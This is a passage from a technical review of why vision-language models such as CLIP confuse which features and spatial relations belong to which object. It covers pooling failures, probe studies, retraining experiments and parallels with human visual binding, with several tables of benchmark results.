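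- The score is the inner product of the two vectors.
- The ideal vector for an image of two objects is the sum of the two objects' vectors, rescaled to length 1.
- An attribute shifts an object's vector towards the attribute's text vector, by the same amount for every object it suits equally well.

The sum of the vectors doesn't show which attribute belongs to which object. A brown dog is the dog vector plus a "brown" vector, and a grey sofa is the sofa vector plus a "grey" vector, so their sum is the same as for a grey dog and a brown sofa.

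The first two assumptions describe CLIP accurately, but the argument depends mostly on the third, which isn't necessary. Kang and colleagues derive it by making the image vector as similar as possible to the objects present and as dissimilar as possible to all others. Their own condition for representing content requires only that present objects score higher than absent ones, which leaves room for the vector to hold more information.

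An embedding space can represent both objects and their roles, as a small example shows. Let dog, sofa and b be vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Suppose "dog left of sofa" is dog + sofa + 0.5b and "sofa left of dog" is dog + sofa − 0.5b, both rescaled to length 1, with the same vectors used for the images and their captions. The word "dog" scores 0.67 with both images, while an absent object at right angles to all three vectors scores 0. Each image scores 1 with its own caption and 0.78 with the reversed one.

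The proof for spatial relations has a similar weakness. It compares three images. The second shares only the objects' locations with the first, and the third shares only their relation, so the first should resemble both. But the proof also requires each image vector to point away from captions that don't fit, which forces the parts that encode the arrangement in the second and third images to be exact opposites. The first image can't resemble both opposites, which produces the contradiction. If captions that don't fit score zero instead, the parts needn't be opposites and the contradiction disappears.

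Lo uses mathematics that others had published to show that a dual encoder with N dimensions can score every present object above every absent one and still prefer the exact caption to all others. This holds for scenes of up to N/2 objects, which is 256 for a 512-dimensional CLIP. The result rules out a general theorem that dual encoders can't bind. It doesn't refute every part of Kang and colleagues' argument, because Lo states the requirements somewhat differently and doesn't cover negation.

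Even if a suitable arrangement of vectors exists, training may not find it. Uselis and colleagues therefore trained small dual encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects. With enough variety in the training data, the models correctly bound features in combinations they had never seen. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share seen in training increased from 30% to 40%. The successful models combined features by something close to multiplication. These experiments tested the binding of features, not roles, and most of the "images" were lists of symbols. They show that dual encoders can learn to bind features, but not that web captions would teach them to do so.

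Lo does find a limit for nested descriptions, such as a dog left of a sofa that is behind a table. The limit applies only to encoders that multiply each part by a role vector, add the parts, rescale the result, and repeat this at every level. With two parts per level, each extra level halves the difference made by swapping two parts at the deepest level, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. In simulations with 512 dimensions, the noise was about 0.44, so only two levels were readable. The proof for finite dimensions is still missing a step, and the limit can't explain why CLIP fails on "dog left of sofa", which has only one level.

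### Why the theorem doesn't cover generative VLMs

Even if the theorem of Kang and colleagues were correct as stated, it would not explain the errors of a generative VLM, because such a model doesn't meet its assumptions. The language model in a generative VLM receives many patch vectors instead of a single image vector, and it produces words instead of an inner product. Kang and colleagues themselves contrast CLIP with such models.

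Their proposed fix keeps the image patches and compares each one with each word of the caption. A small trained network then takes the resulting table of similarities as input. On What's Up, where chance is 25%, this raised CLIP's score from 30.5% to 62.6% without changing its encoders. A network trained on the same data but given only the two pooled vectors scored 25.4%. Part of the gain came from replacing the similarities for words like "left of" with fixed patterns. Without this step, the score was 48.6%.

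Generative models also have a different training objective, which is to predict the next word. If captions that begin "the dog is to the" continue equally often with "left" and "right", a model that can't tell which side the dog is on has an average loss of at least 0.69 on that word, even if the data contain no reversed captions. The pressure to learn relations is still uneven, because few captions mention left or right, and language alone often makes the relation predictable, as with a man and a horse.

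Contrastive training can still indirectly affect a generative VLM that uses CLIP's vision encoder, as LLaVA-1.5 does. It takes experiments to find out whether the encoder's patch vectors contain information about relations, even though the contrastive loss hardly depends on them.

### Training on reversed captions

If reversed captions are too rare, one remedy is to add them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this when they trained CLIP further on COCO to make NegCLIP. For each caption, they generated a wrong one by swapping nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other elements, and they also added similar images to each batch. Each batch now contains an altered version of every image's caption, so ignoring word order adds up to 0.69 to the loss per image instead of about 0.02.

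The overall score rose from 63% to 81% on ARO's relations and from 62% to 71% on its attributes. The results for individual relations vary much more. The middle column gives the results for a model trained on COCO in the same way but without the added negatives.

| Relation | CLIP (%) | COCO training only (%) | NegCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| in | 63 | 63 | 89 |
| on | 52 | 58 | 86 |
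| in front of | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| to the left of | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| to the right of | 49 | 50 | 50 |

Accuracy on "left" and "right" didn't improve at all. These two relations make up 65% of the cases, so NegCLIP's accuracy could be at most 68% if every case counted equally. Its 81% must therefore be an average that gives every relation equal weight.

NegCLIP's largest gains are on relations where swapping the objects usually makes the caption absurd, such as a shirt wearing a man. A dog can be on either side of a sofa, so the text alone doesn't show whether "left" or "right" is correct. NegCLIP may therefore have learned mainly which captions sound normal. The drop for "behind" fits this explanation because a preference for naming the foreground object first would help with "in front of" and hurt with "behind". Most of that drop also appears without the added negatives,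 so it probably comes from the style of COCO's captions.

During training, a generated caption has no image of its own, so it is never the right answer. The model can therefore take a shortcut and learn to reject the caption from its wording.

NegCLIP improved less on tests that give fewer clues in the text. Its score rose from 46% to 86% on ARO's scrambled COCO captions, but only from 62% to 75% on SugarCrepe's swaps. The SugarCrepe gain is harder to explain by wording alone, so the model probably learned something about pairing too. SugarCrepe also draws on COCO, which may have contributed to the gain.

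NegCLIP hardly differed from CLIP on tests less like its training data. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, it scored 33.2% on What's Up and 21.8% on Lewis and colleagues' coloured-shapes test, while a CLIP model of the same size scored 31.9% and 22.2%. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

Giving each reversed caption its own image removes the wording shortcut but hasn't reliably solved the problem. Kang and colleagues trained CLIP on generated scenes in which both the image and the caption had a reversed counterpart, and it scored 25.5% on What's Up, which is near chance. Their training set had only about 20,000 examples, but dual encoders also stayed near chance on left and right in larger tests of relational training by Mostajabdaveh and Zhou.

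## What the vision encoder keeps and what pooling discards

A dual encoder that scores 50% on left and right could have gone wrong at any of three points. The image encoder may never have recorded which object is on the left. It may have recorded this in the patch vectors but lost it when it combined them into one pooled embedding, which Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call a pooling failure. Or the pooled embedding may still contain the answer in a form that the inner product with a caption doesn't pick up, which they call an access failure. The caption scores look the same in all three cases, but probes can tell them apart:

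| Fault | Probe on the patch vectors | Probe on the pooled embedding | Choice of caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | chance | chance | chance |
| Pooling failure | above chance | chance | chance |
| Access failure | above chance | above chance | chance |

### How much binding information one vector holds

Huang and colleagues compared a single summary vector with the full set of visual tokens. They measured feature binding, not relations, but their method gives a precise meaning to the idea that pooling loses information. Let O be the object code of a scene, which lists the combinations of features that are present, and let Z be the model's representation of the image. Binding information is the mutual information between the two:

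I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. In the earlier example of the red and blue shapes, two scenes are equally likely, so H(O) is 1 bit.

Huang and colleagues estimate H(O | Z) by training a probe to predict O from Z and measuring its average loss, because H(O | Z) can't be calculated directly for a large network. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct answer. In the two-scene example, a probe that always assigns the correct scene a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the estimated binding information is 0.85 bits. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(O | Z), so a weak probe can make the estimated binding information too low but not too high.

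The main test used DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder trained on images without captions. Each image showed 18 different objects, drawn from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The test set allowed about a trillion equally likely scenes, which gives an entropy H(O) of 39.9 bits.

| Representation | Probe | Binding information (bits) | Share of H(O) (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 5.7 | 14.3 |
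| Summary token | Four-layer neural network | 19.4 | 48.5 |
| All visual tokens | Attention, then a quadratic readout | 36.8 | 92.2 |

The 48.5% is a lower bound, so a better probe might extract more from the summary token. But the neural network did only slightly better than a much smaller quadratic probe, which reached 44.9%, so a large improvement seems unlikely. The summary token also contains far fewer numbers than the full set of visual tokens, and it had to encode 18 objects.

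A pooled embedding preserves which colour belongs to which shape much better when the scene has two objects. Uselis and colleagues took CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene, subtracted the average vector for one object and added the vector for another, such as the same shape in a different colour. Probes then recognised the edited scene 94% to 98% of the time on three sets of images.

The low linear score also matters for dual encoders, because a caption score is an inner product and is therefore linear in the image vector. Like a linear probe, it can't multiply one entry of that vector by another, such as a "red" entry by a "square" entry, whereas a quadratic probe can. If a dual encoder stored the objects in a crowded scene the way DINOv2 does, most of its binding information couldn't be recovered from any single caption score.

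None of this measures relations, because the object code doesn't change when two objects swap places. Location didn't count as a feature in this test, so an image with a red square to the left of a blue circle has the same object code as its mirror image.

### Splitting an embedding with a mirror

Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right but changes little else. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use this to isolate the part of an embedding that could encode which object is on which side. Let z be the pooled embedding of a photograph and z′ the embedding of its mirror image. They define:

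z⁺ = (z + z′)/2

z⁻ = (z − z′)/2

Adding z⁺ and z⁻ gives z, and subtracting z⁻ from z⁺ gives z′. Mirroring the photograph therefore leaves z⁺ unchanged and reverses the sign of z⁻.

A linear probe or a caption score takes the inner product of the embedding with some vector w. The difference between its scores for the photograph and the mirror image is:

w·z − w·z′ = 2 w·z⁻

The z⁺ part cancels, so a linear score can differ between the two images only because of z⁻. If w is a caption's vector, the photograph scores higher than its mirror image exactly when w·z⁻ is positive.

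An image embedding can contain a relation that comparing it with captions doesn't detect. Suppose a photograph of a dog to the left of a sofa has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and its mirror image has (0.8, −0.6, 0). Then z⁺ is (0.8, 0, 0) and z⁻ is (0, 0.6, 0), and a probe can read which side the dog is on from the second entry. Now suppose the caption "dog left of sofa" has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), and "dog right of sofa" has (0.8, 0, −0.6). All four inner products between images and captions are 0.64, because the image encoder and the text encoder have put the relation in different entries.

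### An access failure in simple photographs

All ten dual encoders that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested seem to have this problem on the What's Up photographs. Caption scores stayed at chance, but a linear probe on z⁻ identified left and right with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. A probe on the whole pooled embedding scored 65% to 94%, so removing the part that mirroring leaves unchanged made the answer easier to find.

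They also checked the caption scores by having each encoder choose between a photograph and its mirror image. One encoder, DFN-B, mostly favoured the unmirrored photograph regardless of the caption, choosing it 63.1% of the time with the correct caption and 62.1% with the opposite one. After correction for such preferences, all ten encoders scored between 47% and 51%.

To see whether a better caption would work, they first tried 22 ordinary ways of stating the relation, which scored 48% to 56%. They then searched a million captions per encoder, chose the pair that worked best on half of the objects and tested it on the other half. Nine encoders stayed near chance, with median scores of 49% to 56%. The tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, reached a median of 67.8% over 20 splits of the objects, but its winning caption starts "somewhat a picture of the the blanket", wording a user is unlikely to type. A finite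 search can't rule out a working caption for the other nine, but the results show that normal wording doesn't retrieve the information.

The geometry of the vectors predicts these scores well. Let m be half the distance between the average "left" image and the average "right" image, measured along the direction in which the two captions differ, and let s be the standard deviation of the images along that direction. If the images follow a normal distribution, the expected accuracy is Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the caption direction is at right angles to the image difference, m is 0 and accuracy is 50%. When m is a tenth of s, accuracy is 54%. For left and right, the predictions differed from the measured scores by 1.6 points on average. With the best possible direction, the formula gives 93.5% for the same image embeddings.

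However, the probe results don't show that the embeddings encode a relation between two objects. In the left-right photographs, the larger object, a table or a chair, stays in the middle of the frame and only the smaller one moves. The smaller object's side of the frame predicts the right answer for 101 of the 102 pairs that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou could check. A probe could therefore almost always succeed on these photographs if the embedding recorded only "mug, table, something small on the left". The access failure is still real, because the embedding contains the information needed to match these photographs to the right captions.

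The result doesn't hold for ordinary photographs either. On the left-right questions in VSR, the probe on the pooled embedding scored between 47.5% and 52.7%, while guessing from the text alone scored 50.1%. In cluttered scenes, pooling doesn't seem to preserve left-right information in a form that a linear probe can recover.

### A pooling failure when two objects trade places

To test whether pooling preserves information about both objects, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou made images in which the position of one object doesn't reveal its relation to the other. They cut two objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them onto a plain background. The pair rotates around a fixed centre in steps of 90 degrees, so object A appears to the right of object B, then below it, to its left and above it. The objects themselves stay upright. They made 300 sets of four, or 1,200 images.

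The first and third images of each set use the same two positions, but with the objects swapped. A probe therefore has to detect which object is in which position. The accuracies below are ranges over the ten encoders.

| What the test asks | Read from | Accuracy (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the objects side by side or one above the other? | Pooled embedding | 99.8–100 | 50 |
| Which object is on which side? | Pooled embedding | 46.3–58.7 | 50 |
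| Which of the four arrangements is it? | Pooled embedding | 47.5–50.8 | 25 |
| Which of the four arrangements is it? | Patch grid | 81.1–98.6 | 25 |
| Which of the four arrangements is it? | Caption scores | 25.2–31.1 | 25 |

Probes on the pooled embedding identify the arrangement almost exactly half the time, the accuracy expected from getting the axis right and choosing the order at random. The patch grid of the same images does contain the order, so it is lost during pooling.

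Non-linear probes didn't find the missing information. To check that these probes could have detected it, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou planted an artificial signal of similar strength in the same embeddings, and the probes recovered it at least 97.8% of the time. Accuracy on the order of the objects also stayed near chance when they used blurred photographs as backgrounds, so the plain background isn't the cause. The RN50-CLIP encoder is a partial exception, reaching 62.8% on a subset of the images and 61.3% with one of the non-linear probes.

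Mostajabdaveh and Zhou leave open why pooling loses the order. A simple model would explain both of their experiments. Suppose each patch vector is the sum of a vector for its object and a vector for its position, and pooling adds up the patches:

- A dog on the left and a sofa on the right give dog + left + sofa + right.
- A sofa on the left and a dog on the right give sofa + left + dog + right.

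The two sums are equal. If the dog is above the sofa, the sum contains "top" and "bottom" instead, so it still distinguishes a vertical arrangement from a horizontal one. In the What's Up photographs, a mug to the left of a central table gives mug + left + table + centre, while a mug to the right gives mug + right + table + centre. These sums differ, so a probe can tell them apart. Real encoders are more complicated, but Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is close to a sum of its objects.

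Pooling can preserve the order of objects. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small dual encoders on images made of a single row of ten pixels, with each object occupying one pixel. The encoders learned to tell left from right, and with enough kinds of object in training, they could also do this for pairs of objects that had never appeared together.

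Yamamoto and colleagues examined a simplified one-layer version of the model and found that part of its attention gave more weight to whichever object was further to the right. If the summary token takes 70% of its content from the right-hand object and 30% from the left-hand one, a dog to the left of a sofa gives 0.3 dog + 0.7 sofa. With the positions swapped, the result is 0.7 dog + 0.3 sofa, so the pooled vector records the order. When they removed the part of the attention that depends on position, accuracy fell to nearly 50%.

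Their training data also made the relation unusually important. One of their set-ups had 2,200 training images, including ten for each ordered pair of objects, and a batch size of 50. If the batches were random, about one in five of the batches containing a given image would also contain its reversed caption, a far higher share than with captions from the web.

### The text encoder pools too

A caption's vector also comes from pooling, and it can lose the relation in the same way. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, changed only one relation in a caption, for example from "on" to "beneath". They trained a probe on the original captions and tested whether it recognised the new relation in the edited ones. With 16 relations, chance accuracy is about 6%.

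The probe identified the relation correctly from CLIP's final caption vector about 13% of the time. A probe given only word counts was right about 43% of the time, so the relation was harder to recover from the caption vector than from word counts. Colours were preserved much better, with accuracy of about 40% from the caption vector and 42% from word counts.

The probe was right about 99% of the time at the position of the relation word. Garg and Shani conclude that CLIP has the information and loses it in pooling. But the vector at that position starts out as the representation of that word, so reading the word from it is nearly trivial and doesn't show that CLIP understood the relation. The captions also had up to five sentences, so the pooled caption vector had to summarise a lot of text. When Garg and Shani cut the captions down to the edited sentence, that vector kept about half of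 the signal that word counts provide.

Another test swapped the two objects in single-sentence captions, for example turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". A probe told the original from the swapped version 57.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. Even that score may be inflated, because the original order is usually the more plausible one.

### Retraining on relations

In Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's experiments, more training on relations didn't fix the caption scores, which suggests that the rarity of reversed captions isn't the only problem.

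One study trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 images and varied the share of captions that stated a true relation from 0% to 100%. The models averaged 50.0% on the left and right relations in What's Up, regardless of that share. Models trained on captions with a randomly chosen relation did just as well. Even when every caption stated a true relation, the text vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987, so the text encoder had barely learned to separate the two words.

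Another experiment put each image in the same batch as its mirrored copy, with "left" and "right" swapped in the copy's caption. A model that ignores the relation can't tell the two captions apart, so it is penalised on every image. Three models trained this way scored 47.1%, 48.5% and 52.9%. Three others, trained on the same images but never with an image and its mirrored copy in the same batch, scored 39.8%, 41.7% and 48.5%. Probes on the pooled embeddings of both groups scored above 70%, so the embeddings contained some information about position that the models didn't use when matching images to captions.

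This is evidence that rarity is not the only obstacle, but the training set had only 65,536 examples, and each model went through them about 440 times. A model could have reduced its loss by memorising which caption belonged to which image, without learning a general rule for left and right.

Further training of existing models also failed. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tried three methods on a CLIP model that started at 50.5%, and it ended between 48.5% and 51.5%. With one method, the model fitted its computer-generated training scenes almost perfectly but did no better on real photographs. Li and colleagues trained CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP on the data used for LLaVA-1.5, with added captions that replaced relations with their opposites, and all three stayed at about 50%.

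Relational training could still work despite these failures. Yamamoto and colleagues succeeded with tiny artificial images, and Mostajabdaveh and Zhou mention an earlier study in which synthetic training scenes raised accuracy on left and right from 49% to between 56% and 57%. All of these runs also used much less data than the public encoders were originally trained on.

### Computing the relation from the patches

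Since the patch grid still shows which object is where, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou go back to it instead of trying to repair the pooled embedding. Their method needs no training. Each of the N patches has a horizontal position xⱼ, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge, and a vector pⱼ in the same space as the caption vectors. They multiply each patch vector by its position and take the average:

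X = (1/N) Σⱼ xⱼ pⱼ

The inner product of the spatial moment, X, with the vector for "sofa" is positive if the patches that resemble a sofa are mostly on the right, and negative if they are mostly on the left. For the query "dog left of sofa", the method calculates X · (sofa − dog) and adds the result, multiplied by a weight, to the usual caption score.

Suppose the dog is at horizontal position −0.5 and the sofa at 0.5, and each patch has a similarity of 1 with its own word and 0 with the other. Ignoring constant factors, the sofa contributes 0.5 and the dog −0.5, so the difference is 1. If they swap places, the difference is −1. The word "left" only determines which object's value is subtracted from the other's, so the text encoder's poor representation of "left" no longer matters. Another moment, computed from vertical positions, handles "above" and "below".

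In one CLIP model, converting each final patch vector to the caption space gave the right answer for only 13.1% of the What's Up photographs, far below chance, probably because background patches matched the object names better than the objects did. Taking the patch vectors from the encoder's pooling step instead raised accuracy to 77.2%.

The main test was a search through 118,287 COCO photographs. Each query named two objects and their relation, and the wrong photographs contained the same kinds of object in the reverse arrangement.

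| Range over ten encoders (%) | Usual score | With the spatial moment | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right: correct photograph beats a reversed one | 51–53 | 81–96 | 50 |
| Above or below: correct photograph beats a reversed one | 50–53 | 78–93 | 50 |
| Left or right: correct photograph ranks first of 21 | 5–6 | 37–75 | 5 |

These results come from tests in which the system already knew which words named the two objects and which named the relation. When a simple program had to extract them from freely worded queries, average accuracy on left and right fell from 87.4% to 62.8%, mostly because the program couldn't interpret many of the queries. The method can make ordinary image search worse. On COCO captions in which the program found a relation, the correct photograph ranked first 19% to 30% of the time, compared with 29% to 53% without the spatial moment. The method also doubles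 or triples the storage per image.

The success of the spatial moment shows that the patches record where each object is, but not that the encoder represents "left of", because the formula itself compares the two positions. An object detector that compares the centres of two boxes is about as accurate (77.5% on VSR, against 76.3% for the spatial moment) but much slower.

Learning to read the patch grid was harder than applying this fixed rule. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained small attention networks on 47,000 examples with pasted objects. The 30 networks that received the patch positions scored at least 98% on new examples of the same kind, but 29 of them scored between 45% and 59% on the What's Up photographs.

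### What generative VLMs receive

Li and colleagues compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same vision encoder but passes the patch tokens to its language model without pooling them. They also retrained LLaVA-1.5 twice using a method that needs less compute, once with the patch tokens and once with only the summary token.

| Model | Left or right in What's Up (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP, pooled embedding | 49.0 |
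| LLaVA-1.5, patch tokens | 96.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 retrained, patch tokens | 84.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 retrained, summary token only | 44.2 |

CLIP's failure on these photographs therefore doesn't come from missing information in its patch vectors. The result for the summary token is harder to interpret, because pooling may have removed the information about which side the object is on, or the language model may not have learned to use it. Probes on similar encoders recovered the side from the pooled embeddings of these photographs, so the second explanation is possible.

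A single vector and an inner product can also be enough if the model receives the question before it creates the vector. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into a dual encoder by taking one vector from the end of its language model and training it with a contrastive loss. It scored 97.1% when the prompt for the image included the question, and 49.5% without it. They think the question helps the model give more weight to the relevant patches. The model may also have computed the answer and stored it in the vector. That would be less useful for image search, because the system would have to process every image again for each new question.

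The pooling failure in dual encoders is therefore a poor explanation for the errors of generative VLMs. A generative VLM that confuses left and right in a simple two-object image has probably received tokens that distinguish the two arrangements. This is less certain for other relations. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's tests use mirroring and rotation, so they cover left, right, above and below, but not "in front of" or "behind", and their images contain no arrows. Newer models may also lose some detail in the adapter. Qwen3-VL, for example, merges four patch vectors into one token, though this is much milder than compressing the whole image into a single vector.

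Huang and colleagues prove that later processing can't add binding information that an earlier representation lacks, and the same reasoning applies to relations. If two images with opposite arrangements produced exactly the same visual tokens, no language model could tell them apart, and it could only guess based on which arrangement is more common.

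## Interference between objects that share features

A generative VLM can receive tokens for a dog on the left and a sofa on the right and still answer wrongly, because it mixes up which features belong to which object. Psychologists studied such mix-ups in people long before VLMs existed, and several researchers now use their theory to explain the models' errors.

### The binding problem in human vision

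Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, proposed that human vision first registers features such as colour and orientation separately, across the whole scene at once. One set of detectors responds to red anywhere in the scene and another to vertical lines, so all the objects share the same detectors. The detectors' responses alone therefore don't show which features belong to the same object, which is the binding problem. According to the theory, people solve it by attending to one location at a time and combining the features there.

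In one experiment, six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to find it. Each extra item added about 29 milliseconds to the search when the target was present and 67 when it was absent. This roughly fits people checking the items one by one, since on average they find a target halfway through but have to check every item to be sure there isn't one. When they looked for a blue letter or an S instead, each extra item added only 3 milliseconds if the target was present. With a single item on the card, finding the green T took no longer than finding the blue letter or the S, so the difficulty came from having several objects.

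If people can't attend to each object in turn, they should sometimes combine features from different objects. In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, Treisman and Schmidt (1982) call these errors illusory conjunctions. Treisman describes one of their experiments in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*. People saw coloured letters and two digits for about 200 milliseconds and had to report the digits first. They paired a colour with the wrong letter on about a third of trials, nearly as often as they reported a correct combination.

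People can also recognise a feature without knowing where it is. In another experiment, participants had to say which of two targets was present and where it was. When they misplaced the target by more than one square of the grid, they still identified it correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who recognised a colour without locating it could report that a scene contains something orange but not what is to the left of it.

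Researchers still dispute what causes illusory conjunctions. A later study, *Illusory conjunctions*, points out that Treisman and Schmidt's test of attention also varied how long people saw the display and how soon they answered. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) attributes many of the errors to crowding, in which items close together interfere with each other's perception. When items were farther apart, the study found that errors depended on the target letter's position relative to the digits and hardly at all on the other letter's position. A VLM could therefore make similar errors without the mechanism that Treisman and Gelade proposed.

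### Search and counting in the models of 2024

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, gave similar tasks to GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four detected a green circle among red circles with perfect accuracy, even with 50 of them. When they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The pattern was the same with coloured spheres and cubes.

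The number of objects alone can't explain these errors, because 50 red circles caused none. But the harder task also required the models to tell an L from a T, while colour alone was enough for the easier one. A later study, *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026), separates the difficulty of distinguishing shapes from that of combining shape with colour. It tested 1,250 people and three small Google models, which answered without reasoning, on displays of 4 to 256 items. The models made few errors when the target had a unique colour or a unique shape. When only the combination was unique, their error rates reached 40% to 50% in large displays with several kinds of distractor. Difficulty with shapes is therefore not the main cause of the errors.

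A search can also be hard when the target differs from the other items in only one feature. In the largest displays, the same models missed about half of the targets that differed only in surface texture.

The models also lacked a strategy that people seem to use. In one condition, people looked for a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. Replacing some of these items with blue circles made the search easier, probably because people could ignore everything blue and had fewer yellow items to check. With 128 items, the replacement reduced the yellow circles from 64 to 42. The models did worse when blue circles were included.

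Campbell and colleagues also found that the models' counting accuracy was very high for one to five objects but dropped sharply with six or more. Accuracy was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects looked the same. They attribute this to interference, but illusory conjunctions can't be the cause when the objects are identical, because swapping features between two red circles changes nothing. More likely, the models failed to distinguish the objects they had already counted from those they hadn't.

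### How a false yellow X arises

Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of interference by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Their example is a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. The X and the first triangle are both green, and the two triangles have the same shape.

The objects in the image come in two colours and two shapes, which allow four combinations. The image contains every combination except a yellow X. A model that keeps only a list of the features present can't rule out a yellow X, because yellow and X are both on the list.

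The shared features also make it easy for a model to move from one object to another by mistake. Suppose it looks up the colour of the X and finds green. If it then uses "green" to find the X again, it may reach the green triangle instead. "Triangle" also fits the yellow triangle, so the model can end up reporting a yellow X. If the yellow triangle were a yellow circle, the set would no longer be a triplet, and the model could not get from the X to yellow this way.

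Campbell and colleagues asked the four models to list the colour and shape of every object in scenes with 8 to 15 objects. They scored each list by the number of edits needed to correct it. Errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects.

This supports the idea that similar objects interfere with each other, but it doesn't show that most of the errors were illusory conjunctions, because the edit count also includes objects the model left out or listed twice. Scenes with few colours and shapes have many triplets, but also many near-identical objects, which are easy to skip.

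### Which relation errors can interference explain?

Campbell and colleagues suggest that VLMs may fail at visual analogies because they have trouble processing several objects at once, rather than because they can't process relations. In their task, a model sees a source pair of objects and has to choose which of two other pairs has the same relations. If the source objects have the same shape but different colours, the objects in the correct pair do too. The researchers showed the model either all three pairs in one image or each pair in its own image.

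| Accuracy (%) | Analogy, one image | Analogy, separate images | Naming relations, one image | Naming relations, separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91 | 99 | 80 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 100 | 88 | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 92 | 99 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 56 | 60 | 84 | 89 |

When each pair of objects was shown in its own image, the three models other than Gemini made fewer than half as many errors in naming relations. Much of their difficulty therefore came from having other pairs in the same image.

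Gemini's results contradict the explanation. It correctly listed the features of all the objects in the single image, yet scored close to chance (50%) on the analogies. Separate images barely helped. GPT-4V also made errors that interference between pairs doesn't explain. With separate images, it listed all the features correctly but still got 9% of the relations wrong.

The task only covers relations such as "same colour", which hold in both directions, so it says nothing about role binding.

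Interference could plausibly explain some of the connections that models miss in dense diagrams. The arrows in a food web often look alike, and a model has to match each one to the two organisms it connects. Distinct colours might help, since Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) found in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* that models counted overlapping shapes better when each had its own colour. But dense diagrams also have more crossings and longer lines to trace, so models' low scores at identifying connections in them aren't clear evidence of interference.

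Other relation errors occur even when there are only two distinct objects, so interference between similar objects does not explain them. Dual encoders score at chance on which side of a table a mug is, although mugs and tables are hard to confuse. A model that reports a man as riding the horse he is standing beside is probably guessing from what usually occurs together. When GPT-4o had to judge left and right from a car's point of view, the difficulty was in changing the viewpoint.

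One could extend the theory by treating position as a feature. A model could then pair a position with the wrong object even when there are only two objects. This extension fits the pooling failure in dual encoders, but it drops the prediction that made the theory testable, that errors should rise with the number of objects and the features they share. It also does not explain the errors of current generative VLMs, since Qwen3-VL-8B is almost perfect on such two-object photographs.

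Distinguishing the types of error is useful because fixing one may do nothing for the others. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) has separate categories for wrong attributes, wrong spatial relations and wrong roles.

### Pointing to one object at a time

People can avoid interference by attending to objects one after another. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested whether VLMs can do the same by writing down the coordinates of each object before describing it. For the example above, a model might write:

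1. x = 20, y = 30: X, green
2. x = 50, y = 30: triangle, green
3. x = 80, y = 30: triangle, yellow

The coordinates become part of the text that the model uses to generate the next words. The model writes the location of the X just before it writes the first "green", which helps it draw on the visual tokens from that location. Once the list is complete, the model can answer from the list's text, which has each colour next to its shape and contains no yellow X.

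To look for signs of interference, Haputhanthri and colleagues first showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in four colours and four shapes and compared the resulting vectors. Letters that shared one feature had moderately similar vectors, as expected if the model reuses the same code for green in a green T and a green L. Such a compositional code is efficient, because eight colours and eight shapes need only 16 codes instead of 64, but it makes the vectors of different objects overlap. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern for a compositional code and at 0.63 with the pattern for a separate code for each combination of colour and shape.

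They then gave the model displays of 50 objects. Among the distractors, the model attended most to those that shared the target's colour or shape, meaning that it drew more on their visual tokens. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this interference causes binding errors. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because attending to objects with the target's colour or shape is also a sensible way to search for it.

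The researchers studied pointing in Molmo-7B, an open model already trained to point. As the model wrote an object's coordinates, its attention was concentrated on that object, with the closest match in layer 19 of the language model. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. This effect was also strongest in layer 19, and came from a few attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that control which tokens it draws on. The paper calls these few "search heads".

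The model also tracked its progress. When the researchers swapped in the attention pattern for a later object, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When they swapped in the pattern for an earlier object, it carried on with the remaining objects instead of counting again from that one. Other VLMs also use internal position indices to keep objects apart. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking a few search heads from the image caused a large drop in performance, while blocking randomly chosen heads did not.

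### What fine-tuning on pointing changed

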